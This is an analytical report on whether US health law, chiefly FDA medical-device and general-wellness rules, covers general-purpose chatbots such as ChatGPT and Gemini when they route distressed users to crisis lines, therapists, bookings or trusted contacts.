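# Regulating general-purpose chatbots as a way into mental health care

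## What chatbots do when a user needs mental health care

A general-purpose chatbot is a conversational AI product that a company offers for any task and does not sell as a health product. The best-known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. People use them to write emails and plan holidays, and also to talk about panic attacks, grief, drinking and thoughts of suicide. When a conversation turns to distress, the companies increasingly have their products point the user to a crisis line, a clinician or a relative. Telling a user what kind of help to seek, or putting the user in contact with it, is called routing.

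Most health law is older than these products, and it is unclear which part of it applies to them. A chatbot that directs people to care might be a general information tool, much like a search engine. It might be a medical device, which in the United States would put it under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It might be a referral service, a business that directs patients to health-care providers, or an unlicensed practitioner doing work that states reserve for therapists. Or it might be an ordinary consumer platform that owes its users some response when they are in crisis. A device maker may have to run a clinical trial, while a platform need only adopt a crisis procedure. The right category depends largely on what the products do, and they do more than they did a year ago.

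### Who takes these problems to a chatbot, and why

The most-quoted figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". It also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. These groups overlap. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first figure comes to about 1.2 million people a week. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) put weekly users above one billion. At the same rate, that would mean about 1.5 million people a week, though the models and detection methods have changed since the estimate.

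OpenAI warned that these numbers could change a lot as its measurement improves. Rare events are hard to count because even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than real cases. If 150 of 100,000 users are in real danger, a detector that wrongly flags one in a hundred of the others would raise about a thousand false alarms. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the 150. Companies face the same trade-off when they act on flags rather than just count them.

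People in that kind of danger are a small share of those who use chatbots for mental health support. Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist and former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, said in a KFF Health News interview that OpenAI engineers had told him 5% to 10% of users rely on ChatGPT for mental health support, which would have been 40 to 80 million people. The figure is second-hand, and "rely on" could cover many kinds of use, but even the lower end is more than thirty times the number of users with explicit signs of suicidal intent. Most people who use ChatGPT this way need something other than an emergency number, if they need help at all.

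*Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health*, a 2025 survey of American adults with a sample balanced by age, sex and race, found that 24% of respondents used language models (the technology behind chatbots) for their mental health. Those users were more often young, male and Black, and had poorer mental health than other respondents. A poll by KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that about three in ten American adults under 30 had asked a chatbot for mental or emotional health advice in the past year. *ChatGPT may be the largest provider of mental health support* (Rousmaniere, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a much higher share, 49%, but all 499 American adults in its sample had an ongoing mental health condition and had already used a language model, so the figure can't be applied to the general public.

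It is a better guide to why people use chatbots for this. According to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*, 90% of those respondents named accessibility as a reason and 70% named affordability. Chatbots cost little or nothing and are available at any hour. Consistent with these answers, KFF's poll found that uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured ones to use AI tools in this way. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing paper for its outside advisers, reports that 57.8 million American adults have a mental illness and that many do not get consistent treatment.

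Nearly 60% of the adults in KFF's poll who had used a chatbot for mental health did not follow up with a professional. Chatbots may have failed to direct some of them to care, but the figure includes people who wanted to complain about a boss, people whom the chatbot had helped enough, and people who looked for a therapist but could not find one they could afford. The lack of follow-up is a problem only for the last group and for people who needed care but never looked for it. Separate evidence covers how often chatbots send people to the right place and whether they go.

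### The six routing functions

Routing covers six functions, and they differ in how much the company decides on the user's behalf.

The oldest and simplest response is to give crisis-line details. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI described training ChatGPT to direct anyone who expresses suicidal intent to professional help, which means the 988 suicide and crisis line in the US, Samaritans in Britain, and the directory findahelpline.com elsewhere. A handoff, the step at which a person passes from a chatbot to a human service, is "warm" when somebody contacts the service on the person's behalf. This handoff is "cold" because the user has to make the call.

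Microsoft's Copilot can search US directories for clinicians by specialty, location, language and insurance, using data from a company called H1 Ribbon. Microsoft says the feature is not a recommender system, does not personalise results and presents all options impartially. It also asks users to report mistakes, especially about which insurance a clinician accepts and where they practise, since these errors waste patients' time most directly.

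Triage means judging how urgent a person's need is and what level of care fits it. Under-escalation is sending a person to less urgent care than they need, and over-escalation is sending them to more urgent care than they need. ChatGPT performs some triage whenever it suggests seeing a doctor soon or going to an emergency department now. OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) that its physician advisers helped shape "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". In June 2026 it reported in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that a newer model was better at recognising when a user may need urgent care.

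Recommending a named clinician differs from listing several because a person or software has chosen one. Google's Gemini comes close to doing this through Zocdoc, an online marketplace for medical appointments that Google connected to the chatbot in August 2026. Zocdoc says users get in-network providers, real availability and "options that fit their needs". Whether this amounts to a recommendation depends on how the software orders the options and how Gemini words them, which neither company's announcement explains.

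The same link, between Google's Gemini and Zocdoc, is the clearest example of booking or passing on information. Lowe (2026), in *Now you can connect even more of your favorite apps and services*, announced it for Google in half a sentence, after a service for finding a home professional. According to Pennic (2026), in *Zocdoc Partners with Google Gemini for Real-Time Healthcare Appointment Booking*, adult users in the United States can reach more than 200,000 providers across more than 10,000 insurance plans and complete the booking inside the chat. Zocdoc's appointments are typically within 24 to 72 hours, while the national average wait to see a physician is more than 31 days. These figures cover all of medicine, and therapists with room for new patients may be scarcer. There is demand for the feature, as 28% of people who use AI for health information use it to look for places to get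 care, according to EMARKETER's *Gemini brings agentic healthcare booking to users with Zocdoc integration*.

Alerting a third person is the most intrusive of the six responses. OpenAI notifies parents when a teenager whose account is linked to theirs shows signs of acute distress, and since May 2026 it has offered a similar feature to adults.

### Trusted Contact

OpenAI set out the adult version in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). It works like this:

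1. A user opens ChatGPT's settings and nominates one adult, such as a friend, relative or caregiver.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. Without an acceptance the feature stays off, and the user can ask someone else.
3. Automated systems monitor the user's conversations. If they detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and offers some opening lines for getting in touch with the contact first.
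4. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the case. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a short email, text message or in-app notice.

ChatGPT's notice to the contact gives the general reason, that self-harm came up in a worrying way, but doesn't include the chat. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend* quotes its wording, that the user "may be going through a difficult time" and that the contact should check in. The notice also links to advice on how to have that conversation. Either the user or the contact can end the arrangement at any time.

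OpenAI uses human reviewers because of the false alarms described above. These errors matter more here than in a statistical estimate, because a mistaken message to a user's mother could do harm. Review also takes time, and even an hour may be a long wait for someone with a suicide plan. OpenAI presents the feature as one of several safeguards, and ChatGPT still shows crisis lines in the meantime. In August 2025, OpenAI said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons, but that it might refer cases where a user threatened someone else.

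All of this depends on users setting up the feature beforehand. For *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a National Public Radio reporter went looking for the feature in September 2026. She, her editor and several other users they asked had never seen a prompt about it. A colleague who had never used ChatGPT then created an account, and nothing in the sign-up mentioned the feature. When she asked the chatbot about it by voice, the chatbot replied that it saw no such feature and that she might be thinking of another app. After the reporter corrected it, the chatbot confirmed that the feature existed and explained how to turn it on.

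This was one new account and one conversation. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the feature does not yet work in voice mode, which may explain part of the confusion, but the silent sign-up is harder to explain. The spokesperson said ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to someone who is typing and appears to be in distress, and that adoption had been good, but gave no number.

That timing bothered some of the suicide-prevention specialists NPR spoke to. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University would offer the feature to everyone before any emergency. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention charity, found the steps simple but thought they would be harder for someone very upset. In her focus groups, people who had lived through suicidal crises and sometimes used chatbots had asked for something like this that they could set up while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman,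 who runs a suicide-prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, said that people who are seriously considering suicide tend to believe they are a burden, so a prompt from a chatbot may not persuade them to name a contact. The people most likely to enrol may well be those who already have someone to call.

### Assistants with a clinic behind them

Some companies own the care service to which their chatbot refers users. Amazon bought the primary-care chain One Medical, and in January 2026 it added an assistant called Health AI to the One Medical app. In March it began extending the assistant to customers of its main website and shopping app. Health AI can read a patient's medical records, explain test results and renew prescriptions. It also helps the patient choose between a virtual visit, an in-person appointment and urgent care, according to Amazon, and can then book the visit, often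 for the same or next day.

Amazon's Health AI offers a fairly warm handoff to clinicians. Fierce Healthcare's *Amazon launches health AI agent on its website* reports that when Health AI recommends a One Medical clinician, the patient decides whether to send a summary of the conversation. One Medical's chief medical officer, Andrew Diamond, said patients have this choice because some people tell an AI things they would not tell their own doctor. In mental health care, the chat may contain exactly what the clinician needs to know, but the patient may refuse to share it.

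Amazon gives eligible Prime members five free message consultations for a list of more than thirty common conditions, and everyone else pays $29 a visit. The published examples include colds, pink eye and hair loss, but no psychiatric condition. Mental health programmes from partners including Talkspace and Rula are in a separate tool, the Health Benefits Connector, which Amazon offers to shoppers who may be eligible for them through their benefits. So a person who tells Amazon's Health AI about depression can probably see a primary-care clinician quickly, but reaching a therapist takes another step.

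Amazon sells Health AI as a health product, which puts it outside the definition of a general-purpose chatbot. Health in ChatGPT is harder to classify because it is a tab inside a product that people also use for homework and spreadsheets. OpenAI opened it to a waiting list in January 2026, under the name ChatGPT Health, and began rolling it out to US users that July, according to *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Users can connect Apple Health, supported US provider portals, One Medical and the testing company Function Health, according to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*. The company has said from the start that the feature is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", and its executives repeated this at the July launch, as Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports. By then more than 300 million people a week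 were asking ChatGPT about health, up from 230 million in January.

OpenAI, which has no clinic of its own, wrote in August 2025 that it was exploring ways to connect people with certified therapists before they reach a crisis, and "considering how we might build a network of licensed professionals" whom users could reach through ChatGPT. It added that this would take time. Others soon described the idea as a plan. eMHIC's *OpenAI’s Curated Therapist Network Set to Accelerate Global Demand*, from an international digital mental health group, described a global network of pre-vetted therapists that OpenAI "has announced plans to create".

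No such network appears to exist as of December 2026. OpenAI's later account of this work, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), covers parental controls, the coming Trusted Contact feature, new testing methods and the lawsuits against the company, but not therapists. The network is the harder of the two ideas OpenAI floated in that August post, because it requires finding enough clinicians. The other, alerts to a chosen contact, became a product within nine months.

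### A case to test the categories on

Suppose a user writes to a general-purpose chatbot late at night. They say that they have hardly slept for weeks and that things feel hopeless, and they ask it to find them a therapist who takes their insurance.

The request itself is clerical, and a directory could answer it. The two sentences before it are what make the case hard. Clinicians treat both hopelessness and lost sleep as warning signs for suicide, yet both are also common in people who are exhausted, grieving or depressed and in no immediate danger. Weeks of very little sleep can even point to mania, where the right first step may be a psychiatrist. The user has said nothing about suicide, so the message would not obviously count among OpenAI's "explicit indicators", nor obviously set off a Trusted Contact alert. Each of the six functions is still open to the chatbot:

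| Function | What it could look like for this user |
|---|---|
| Giving crisis-line details | Shows the 988 number alongside the answer |
| Listing providers | Lists nearby therapists who accept the user's plan |
| Triage | Asks about suicidal thoughts, then suggests help tonight, this week or when a place opens |
| Recommending a named clinician | Puts one therapist forward as the right choice |
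| Booking or passing on information | Reserves Thursday's opening and sends the therapist a summary |
| Alerting a third person | Has a notice sent to the user's sister, if the user nominated her earlier |

A chatbot that only lists therapists answers the question but may miss an emergency. One that gives only the 988 number may frighten or annoy someone who wanted an appointment, and leaves them without one. Most people would probably want some of both, but legal problems begin when a chatbot combines them.

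### Five legal terms

Under section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, medical devices include products "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. Software can qualify, but Congress excluded some kinds, including software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has no connection to disease. In a paper for its advisers' November 2025 meeting, the FDA described digital mental health devices as including "uses that increase a patient's access to mental health professionals". Read broadly, that phrase could cover a chatbot that finds someone a therapist. According to its disclaimer, the paper is for discussion only and sets no policy.

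The definition depends on the product's intended use, which an FDA regulation, 21 CFR 801.4, defines as the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from what the company says, how it designed the product and the circumstances in which it distributes it. A disclaimer is therefore evidence of intended use but doesn't settle the question. OpenAI's statement that Health in ChatGPT is not for diagnosis or treatment is evidence against a medical purpose, but the physicians' work on how strongly it should urge people to see a clinician might be evidence for one.

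Some software meets the legal definition of a medical device, but the FDA does not currently intend to enforce the device rules against it because the risk is low. This policy is called enforcement discretion. The FDA's examples include an app that offers a "skill of the day" to patients with a diagnosed psychiatric condition when their anxiety rises, and one that sends reminders and encouragement to people recovering from addiction. These products are still legally devices, and the agency could decide to enforce the rules without going back to Congress.

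A professional licence is a state's permission to do work that the state otherwise prohibits. Each US state licenses its own psychologists, counsellors, clinical social workers and physicians, through boards that set training requirements, hear complaints and can revoke licences. States commonly protect both the title and the practice, so an unlicensed person may not call themselves a psychologist, or diagnose or treat mental disorders under another name. A therapist generally needs a licence in the state where the patient is, so anyone building a national network of therapists inside a chatbot would have to match users to clinicians state by state.

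A **referral service** is a business that directs patients to health-care providers, often for a fee. The main legal concern is the fee, since a business paid for each patient has a reason to send people to whoever pays. Federal law makes it a crime to pay for referrals of patients whose care Medicare and similar programmes cover, and some states regulate referral businesses more widely. Chatbot routing already involves some kind of payment. When a patient finds a clinician through Gemini, the clinician owes Zocdoc its standard booking fee.

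## The view that a chatbot is a general information tool

Companies that run general-purpose chatbots would like the law to treat the chatbots roughly like medical encyclopedias. On this view, telling a distressed user to call 988 or look for a therapist is providing information, which a company can do without becoming a medical device maker. OpenAI takes this position on Health in ChatGPT, which it says exists to "support, not replace, medical care" by helping people with everyday questions. FDA documents give this view considerable support, though the support is weakest on triage.

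### What its defenders argue

*Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, opposes regulating wellness chatbots as medical devices on grounds of access. It followed the November 2025 meeting at which the FDA's outside advisers discussed AI devices for mental health. It starts from the maker's intent, on which the legal definition of a device depends. Chatbots such as Ash and Wysa offer coping skills, mindfulness exercises and reframing in the style of cognitive behavioural therapy, and their makers say they do not provide treatment. Rejoyn and DaylightRx are sold as treatments for diagnosed conditions, so both apps are devices, and the article accepts this.

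Regulation would also add costs. Registration alone is $11,423 a year, and the FDA also wants paperwork on performance and risk before and after launch. Reason expects this burden to make cheap, round-the-clock help harder to get, amid a shortage of professionals that affects millions of Americans. The fee would be negligible for OpenAI or Google but might matter to a start-up, and the evidence the FDA asks for would be a burden for every developer.

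Parts of this argument work better for ChatGPT than for the apps Reason was defending. OpenAI sells ChatGPT for every purpose, so it is harder to show that its purpose is medical. Reason's premise that chatbots do not evaluate their users works less well, because a chatbot that asks someone about suicidal thoughts before suggesting where to go is evaluating them. Reason also cites a 51% reduction in depressive symptoms from a chatbot called Therabot, and relieving those symptoms is what a treatment does. This doesn't contradict Reason's argument, because the legal test is what the maker intends, and many things that aren't devices relieve low mood. But a company that advertised the 51% reduction would come close to making a medical claim.

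The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, made a narrower and more lawyerly case in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (October 2026). Device makers, health systems and developers of the models behind chatbots contributed to the comments, which responded to an FDA discussion paper published that August. The paper covered medical devices that use generative AI, the kind of AI that composes new text or images. The Chamber asks the FDA to settle whether each software function meets the statutory definition of a device, exclusions included, before weighing its risk. In its view, none of the use of generative AI, the clinical setting or the presence of safeguards should decide that question, and the FDA should not presume that a tool is riskier because patients use it. The Chamber doesn't argue that routing is always outside device law.

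If the FDA treated a chatbot's crisis detection as proof of a medical purpose, companies would have a reason to leave it out, which could affect whether users are directed to mental health care.

### What Congress left out of device law

Much of the information view rests on a product's intended use. The FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) gives the example of an app that switches on a phone's light. The app is not a medical device if the company offers it for general lighting, but it becomes one if the company promotes it to doctors for examining patients, because the light then does the job of a conventional instrument such as an ophthalmoscope, which doctors use to look into eyes. Defenders of the information view would compare a general-purpose chatbot to the app offered for general lighting.

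They also rely on the exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software, which the 21st Century Cures Act added in 2016 as section 520(o)(1)(B) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It covers only software "unrelated to the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, prevention, or treatment" of any disease or condition. Another part of section 520(o) excludes some software that supports clinical decisions, but only if a health professional can independently review the basis for its suggestions. That exclusion is of little use to OpenAI because most people who ask ChatGPT to find them a therapist are not health professionals.

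*General Wellness* (2026), guidance that the FDA revised in January 2026, explains how the agency reads the healthy-lifestyle exclusion. A product must be for general wellness only and present a low risk. Claims about relaxation, stress, sleep and self-esteem qualify as long as they mention no disease, but a claim to treat an anxiety disorder does not. Claims that link a healthy habit to an illness fall in between, such as the claim that an app that tracks sleep, work and exercise "may help living well with anxiety". According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, the FDA exercises enforcement discretion over software with that sort of claim, whereas wellness software with no link to disease isn't a device.

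The FDA's questions about risk are mostly physical. It asks whether a product pierces the skin, is an implant, or uses technology that could endanger people without regulatory controls, as lasers could. A chatbot is neither invasive nor an implant, but whether it could endanger people is harder to judge when a suicidal user is confiding in it.

The revised guidance also sets conditions under which a wellness product may suggest professional help. The FDA wrote them with wearable sensors in mind, so they apply to a chatbot only by analogy. A notice that seeing a health professional may be helpful is acceptable if it

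- names no disease or medical condition;
- does not call the user's result abnormal, pathological or diagnostic;
- gives no clinical threshold, diagnosis or treatment recommendation; and
- does not belong to continuing alerts or monitoring for managing a disease.

A product loses its wellness status if one of its prompts recommends specific clinical action. *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), from the law firm Covington & Burling, warns that the revision raises new questions and some ambiguities, and a chatbot runs into them quickly.

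A user who has hardly slept for weeks and feels hopeless might tell a chatbot that they want a therapist. The chatbot would stay within the FDA's conditions if it replied that talking to a professional might help. But if it added that lost sleep and hopelessness can be signs of depression, it would be naming a disease, and if it told the user to go to an emergency department that night, it would be prompting a specific clinical action. The vaguest answer is therefore the safest for the company, even though it may well be the worst for the user.

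Software that loses wellness status does not automatically become a device, though. The FDA told its advisers in 2025 that some software falls outside the device definition even without section 520(o). A chatbot company can still argue that its product does not meet the definition because the company never intended a medical use.

### The six functions against the FDA's examples

The best support for the information view is the FDA's guidance on software functions, first issued in 2013 and last updated in September 2022. The guidance is not binding, but it gives many examples of functions that the FDA does not consider devices, functions that may be devices but fall under enforcement discretion, and functions that it regulates. The agency judges each function separately, even when one product has several, so ChatGPT could fall outside device rules when it drafts an email and be subject to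 them when it does something medical.

| Routing function | Nearest example in the FDA's lists | How the FDA treats the example |
|---|---|---|
| Giving crisis-line details | Lists of emergency hotlines and nurse advice lines | Not a device |
| Listing providers | Finding nearby doctors and medical facilities | Not a device |
| Triage | A symptom checklist with advice on when to see a professional; a questionnaire that suggests a type of facility | May be a device, but the FDA does not enforce the rules |
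| Recommending a named clinician | No direct example; the closest is matching patients with clinical trials | Not a device |
| Booking or passing on information | Appointment reminders; tools for describing a possible condition to a professional | Not a device |
| Alerting a third person | An app with which a patient sends an alert to first responders | May be a device, but the FDA does not enforce the rules |

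A chatbot that only provided hotline numbers, provider lists, and educational materials on coping with stress would be among the clearest examples of health software outside device law. The FDA accepts that software may filter hotline and provider information to suit the patient, so letting users search by insurance plan or language would not change this. *Examples of Software Functions That Are NOT Medical Devices*, a page on the agency's website, also lists digital education materials of this kind.

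The FDA regulates software that analyses a particular patient's information and gives that patient a diagnosis or treatment recommendation, but its examples suggest that triage advice on where to seek care, or how soon, does not count. The checklist example covers software that takes a user's symptoms and returns a list of possible conditions, which is closer to diagnosis than much of what a cautious chatbot says. The questionnaire example covers software that recommends to users "the type of health care facility most appropriate to their needs", as a chatbot does when it asks a few questions and suggests urgent care instead of an emergency department.

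Even so, this is only enforcement discretion, so defenders of the information view cannot point to a finding that triage software isn't a device.

None of the FDA's non-device examples covers recommending a named clinician. One does cover software that matches patients with potentially suitable clinical trials and puts them in touch with the investigators. That resembles choosing a therapist for someone by specialty, insurance and opening hours. It is less like steering the sleepless user to a psychiatrist instead of a counsellor on suspicion of mania, because that choice depends on a clinical assessment, and none of the examples includes one.

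Booking is clerical, and the worst result is usually a wasted trip. Alerts are a harder case because the patient or a caregiver creates and sends the alert in the FDA's example, whereas OpenAI's software and reviewers decide when to send one in Trusted Contact. Trusted Contact also resembles software that the FDA does regulate, which analyses a patient's medical information, detects a life-threatening condition such as stroke or sepsis, and alerts a health professional. The resemblance is loose because Trusted Contact analyses ordinary conversation and alerts a friend.

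Sending the alert to a friend may not do much to keep the software from counting as a device. The FDA's wellness guidance does include, among its non-device examples, a food diary that can alert a family member to unhealthy eating. But the classification seems to depend on what the software concludes about the person before it sends the alert, and detecting that someone may be suicidal is more like detecting sepsis than a bad diet. Innolitics, a consultancy for makers of medical software, advises companies in *2026 Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidance Updates* (2026) to expect the FDA to treat suicide detection in patient chats as a device. It is similarly wary of language models that make urgent mental health triage decisions. It is less concerned about ChatGPT as a source of general health information, and says its status depends on intended use and marketing.

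### A checklist that writes its own questions

Both of the FDA's triage examples seem to describe software whose questions were written in advance. The examples are also old, and one of the last entries on the FDA's web list of them is dated August 2016, years before ChatGPT. Ten yes-or-no questions allow 1,024 sets of answers, and a clinician could check the advice given for each one. A chatbot has no such list to check, because it makes up its questions as it goes, takes answers in the user's own words, and may respond differently to two people who type the same thing. The FDA says it leaves symptom checklists alone because they pose a lower risk, but that judgement doesn't automatically apply to chatbots.

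Conversation also blurs the line between functions. An ordinary app has separate buttons for finding a doctor and checking symptoms, and the FDA can treat them separately, but a chatbot handles both in one text box. Suppose the chatbot lists some therapists who take the user's insurance, and the user replies that none of them has an opening until next month. The chatbot asks about thoughts of self-harm, and the user says "sometimes". The chatbot then tells the user to go to a crisis centre tonight instead of waiting for an appointment. The conversation began with something on the FDA's non-device list and ended with an urgent instruction, and it is hard to say at which message its function changed.

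Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a health-care law firm's summary of the FDA's August discussion paper, describes a proposal to rate each function on two scales. The first runs from providing information, through directing action, to taking action, and the second measures how serious the harm could be if the user relies on a wrong output. The FDA regards directiveness as a matter of degree, so an answer can become more directive as it gets more specific or personal, even if it avoids words like "recommend" and "should". The agency asked for comments on conversations that drift towards instructions, and on software that escalates care, where it is considering both too little escalation and too much.

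It also observed that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an output less directive. The Chamber, which does not favor heavier regulation, called this correct. *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, from another law firm, Crowell & Moring, concluded that the FDA will go by substance and context and won't be bound by a company's label. Routing complicates the problem because "talk to a professional" is often the entire advice, so the same words can be a disclaimer in one message and an instruction in another.

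Defenders of the information view can reply that the FDA's discussion paper is about devices and leaves open which functions are devices. The FDA stated when it introduced *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is not guidance, even in draft, and proposes no change of policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency did not address the threshold question, and remarked only that some or all of the generative AI functions now spreading through health care may fall outside the focus of its oversight. On this reading, directiveness is a measure of a device's risk and cannot make a product a device.

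That is a fair reading of the paper, but it makes the question depend entirely on intended use again. Hall Render's lawyers advise companies assessing intended use to look beyond their own product claims to the outputs a tool will realistically produce. OpenAI already tests the model behind Health in ChatGPT against physician-written criteria that include "appropriate escalation of care". Those who think such a chatbot is a medical device mainly argue that a company's design choices, and its knowledge of how people use the product, can give the product a medical purpose that the company disclaims.

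### Whether the technique should matter

A better reply is that whether a chatbot is regulated shouldn't depend on how its software works. The FDA doesn't regulate a product as a device merely because it contains AI, and its software guidance applies to a function regardless of the platform it runs on. Someone who reads "call or text 988" runs the same risk whether the words came from a web page or a language model. If a fixed questionnaire can send people to urgent care without FDA review, it is hard to see why a chatbot that gives the same people the same advice should need it.

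Treating a chatbot as a general information tool is adequate when it provides hotline numbers and provider lists. For triage, this view leaves out how often the advice is wrong. "See someone this week" is good advice for most unhappy people and dangerous for a few, so the risk depends on how the chatbot decides who receives it. A chatbot may sort people better than a checklist does, since it can follow up on a remark that no checklist anticipated, but it may also do worse. Reading the output won't show which is the case, and the performance of symptom checkers in practice gives some reason to test both chatbots and checklists before trusting them.

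Judging chatbots by their output also weakens the companies' argument. If the risk depends on the output, companies don't lower it by calling the product an information tool or saying it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The Chamber wants the FDA to consider whether a qualified person reviews an output before anyone acts on it, and how urgent the situation is. When someone consults ChatGPT alone late at night, there is usually no reviewer, and the situation may be very urgent.

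Routing has a safeguard that other medical advice lacks, because it is supposed to end with a clinician. If the chatbot over-escalates, the clinician can send the person home, though with some expense and worry. The safeguard may not work when the chatbot under-escalates, because the person may never reach a clinician who could catch the mistake.

### What device status might do to the answers

For now the companies have the outcome they want. After the discussion paper came out, the trade publication MedTech Dive reported that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's purview, and that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that uses generative AI. Sidley's *U.S. FDA and CMS Actions on Generative AI-Enabled Mental Health Devices* (2025) reports that the agency said at the November 2025 meeting that it was concentrating on apps that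 provide therapy for specific psychiatric disorders. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that the FDA had received hundreds of comments on the August paper. Covington's lawyers think formal policy could be months or years away, noting that the FDA issued a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and did not produce the key guidance until years later.

Reason's concern that people will lose simple help is overstated if it refers to hotline numbers, which the FDA has shown no interest in regulating. The concern is more plausible for triage. A company worried that its chatbot would count as a medical device could drop the follow-up questions and show every distressed user the same phone number. The chatbot would then stay safely in the FDA's non-device category, but a person who wanted a therapist would get little more than the 988 number.

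Something similar already happens elsewhere in health software. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", because companies stick to uses that don't trigger device rules until the agency says what it wants. The Chamber warned the FDA about the same incentive, which it expects to be strongest where a small difference in how the agency describes a product greatly changes what its maker must do. Chatbot triage is an obvious example, since a single follow-up question can move a conversation across the regulatory line.

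## The view that a chatbot that assesses need is a medical device

OpenAI's statement that Health in ChatGPT is not for diagnosis or treatment would settle its legal status if companies could pick a category by announcing it. Critics want the FDA to look instead at what the chatbot does and what OpenAI knows about its users. Their argument runs like this:

1. A product is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, mitigating or preventing disease, and the law judges that intention objectively.
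2. Besides advertising, the evidence of intention includes the product's design and the maker's knowledge of how people use it.
3. Chatbots screen people's symptoms and send them to care, and their makers know this.
4. So the chatbot is a device, whatever disclaimer the company attaches.

FDA regulations support the premises about evidence, and OpenAI largely concedes the premise about screening in its publications. The doubtful part is how much a maker's knowledge of how people use its product can count, because OpenAI also knows that people use ChatGPT for nearly everything else.

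### The argument from actual use

Quincy Martin and Alex Peile make the boldest case for this view in *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, published in May 2026 by the Petrie-Flom Center, Harvard's health law centre. They focus on the product OpenAI then called ChatGPT Health, which they expect many people to use to avoid the time and cost of seeing a doctor. Its answers draw on records the user has uploaded, so they look more reliable than the medical website WebMD. Yet they note that OpenAI's advertising mentioned no safeguard against someone using the product to diagnose an unexplained ailment. They treat this omission as part of the design, arguing that a company intends a use if it could block it and doesn't. They conclude that the product's intended use "encompasses symptom-based diagnosis and referral" and that the FDA should be obliged to act.

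In its December 2025 *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, the research institute Data & Society reports that language models regularly work as mental health tools, however their developers label them. It adds that many developers choose words like "wellness" and "companionship" to stay out of device law. Stanford HAI (2025), writing to the FDA the same month with researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and Carnegie Mellon University, describes chatbots as being in a "legal gray zone", where companies stay by marketing their products as wellness products or adding disclaimers.

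Both groups stop short of Martin and Peile's conclusion. Data & Society wants the FDA to adapt its ideas of intended use to open-ended conversation, which suggests that the current ones don't fit well. Stanford HAI wants the government to require companies to designate a separate therapy version of their chatbots, with stricter safety protocols. That requirement would add much less if ChatGPT were already plainly a device.

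Martin and Peile also do not distinguish diagnosis from referral. The statute mentions diagnosis but not referral, so the claim that a chatbot is a medical device when it refers people without assessing them needs a separate argument.

### What a maker's knowledge can prove

The FDA rewrote its regulation on intended use, 21 CFR 801.4, in 2021 because of a problem with off-label use. Doctors may use an authorised drug or device for a purpose the FDA has not approved, and an older sentence in the regulation required a maker that knew of such a use to supply labelling for it. The new labelling would need new approval, so companies feared that their sales became unlawful as soon as they learned of the use. The FDA set out the history in a proposed rule published in the Federal Register in 2020. It had proposed deleting the sentence in 2015 and adopted different wording in January 2017, but industry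 groups petitioned against that version and it never took effect.

Under the current text of *Meaning of intended uses* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, a maker's intention may be shown by people using its product, with its knowledge, for a purpose it neither labels nor advertises. Under an exception added in 2021, the FDA will not regard a firm as intending an unapproved use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers are prescribing or using its device that way.

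This exception covers only devices that the FDA has already authorised or exempted from review, and only their use by health professionals. When the agency published the final rule in the Federal Register (2021), it added in a footnote that its position does not extend to products that are not already lawfully on the market for at least one medical use.

| Product | Who puts it to the unadvertised use | What the maker's knowledge can show |
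|---|---|---|
| Device that the FDA has authorised or exempted | Health care providers | Evidence of intention, but not enough alone |
| Device that the FDA has authorised or exempted | Patients acting on their own | Evidence of intention; the exception does not apply |
| Product with no authorised medical use, such as ChatGPT | Anyone | Evidence of intention; the exception does not apply |

The critics are right that OpenAI can't rely on the exception. They would also have little trouble proving knowledge, because OpenAI has published an estimate of how many users talk about planning suicide. But knowledge isn't necessarily sufficient. In the Federal Register notice, the FDA said the various kinds of evidence were relevant but not necessarily determinative, though one piece might decide some cases. It also said the amendment brought no new products under its authority.

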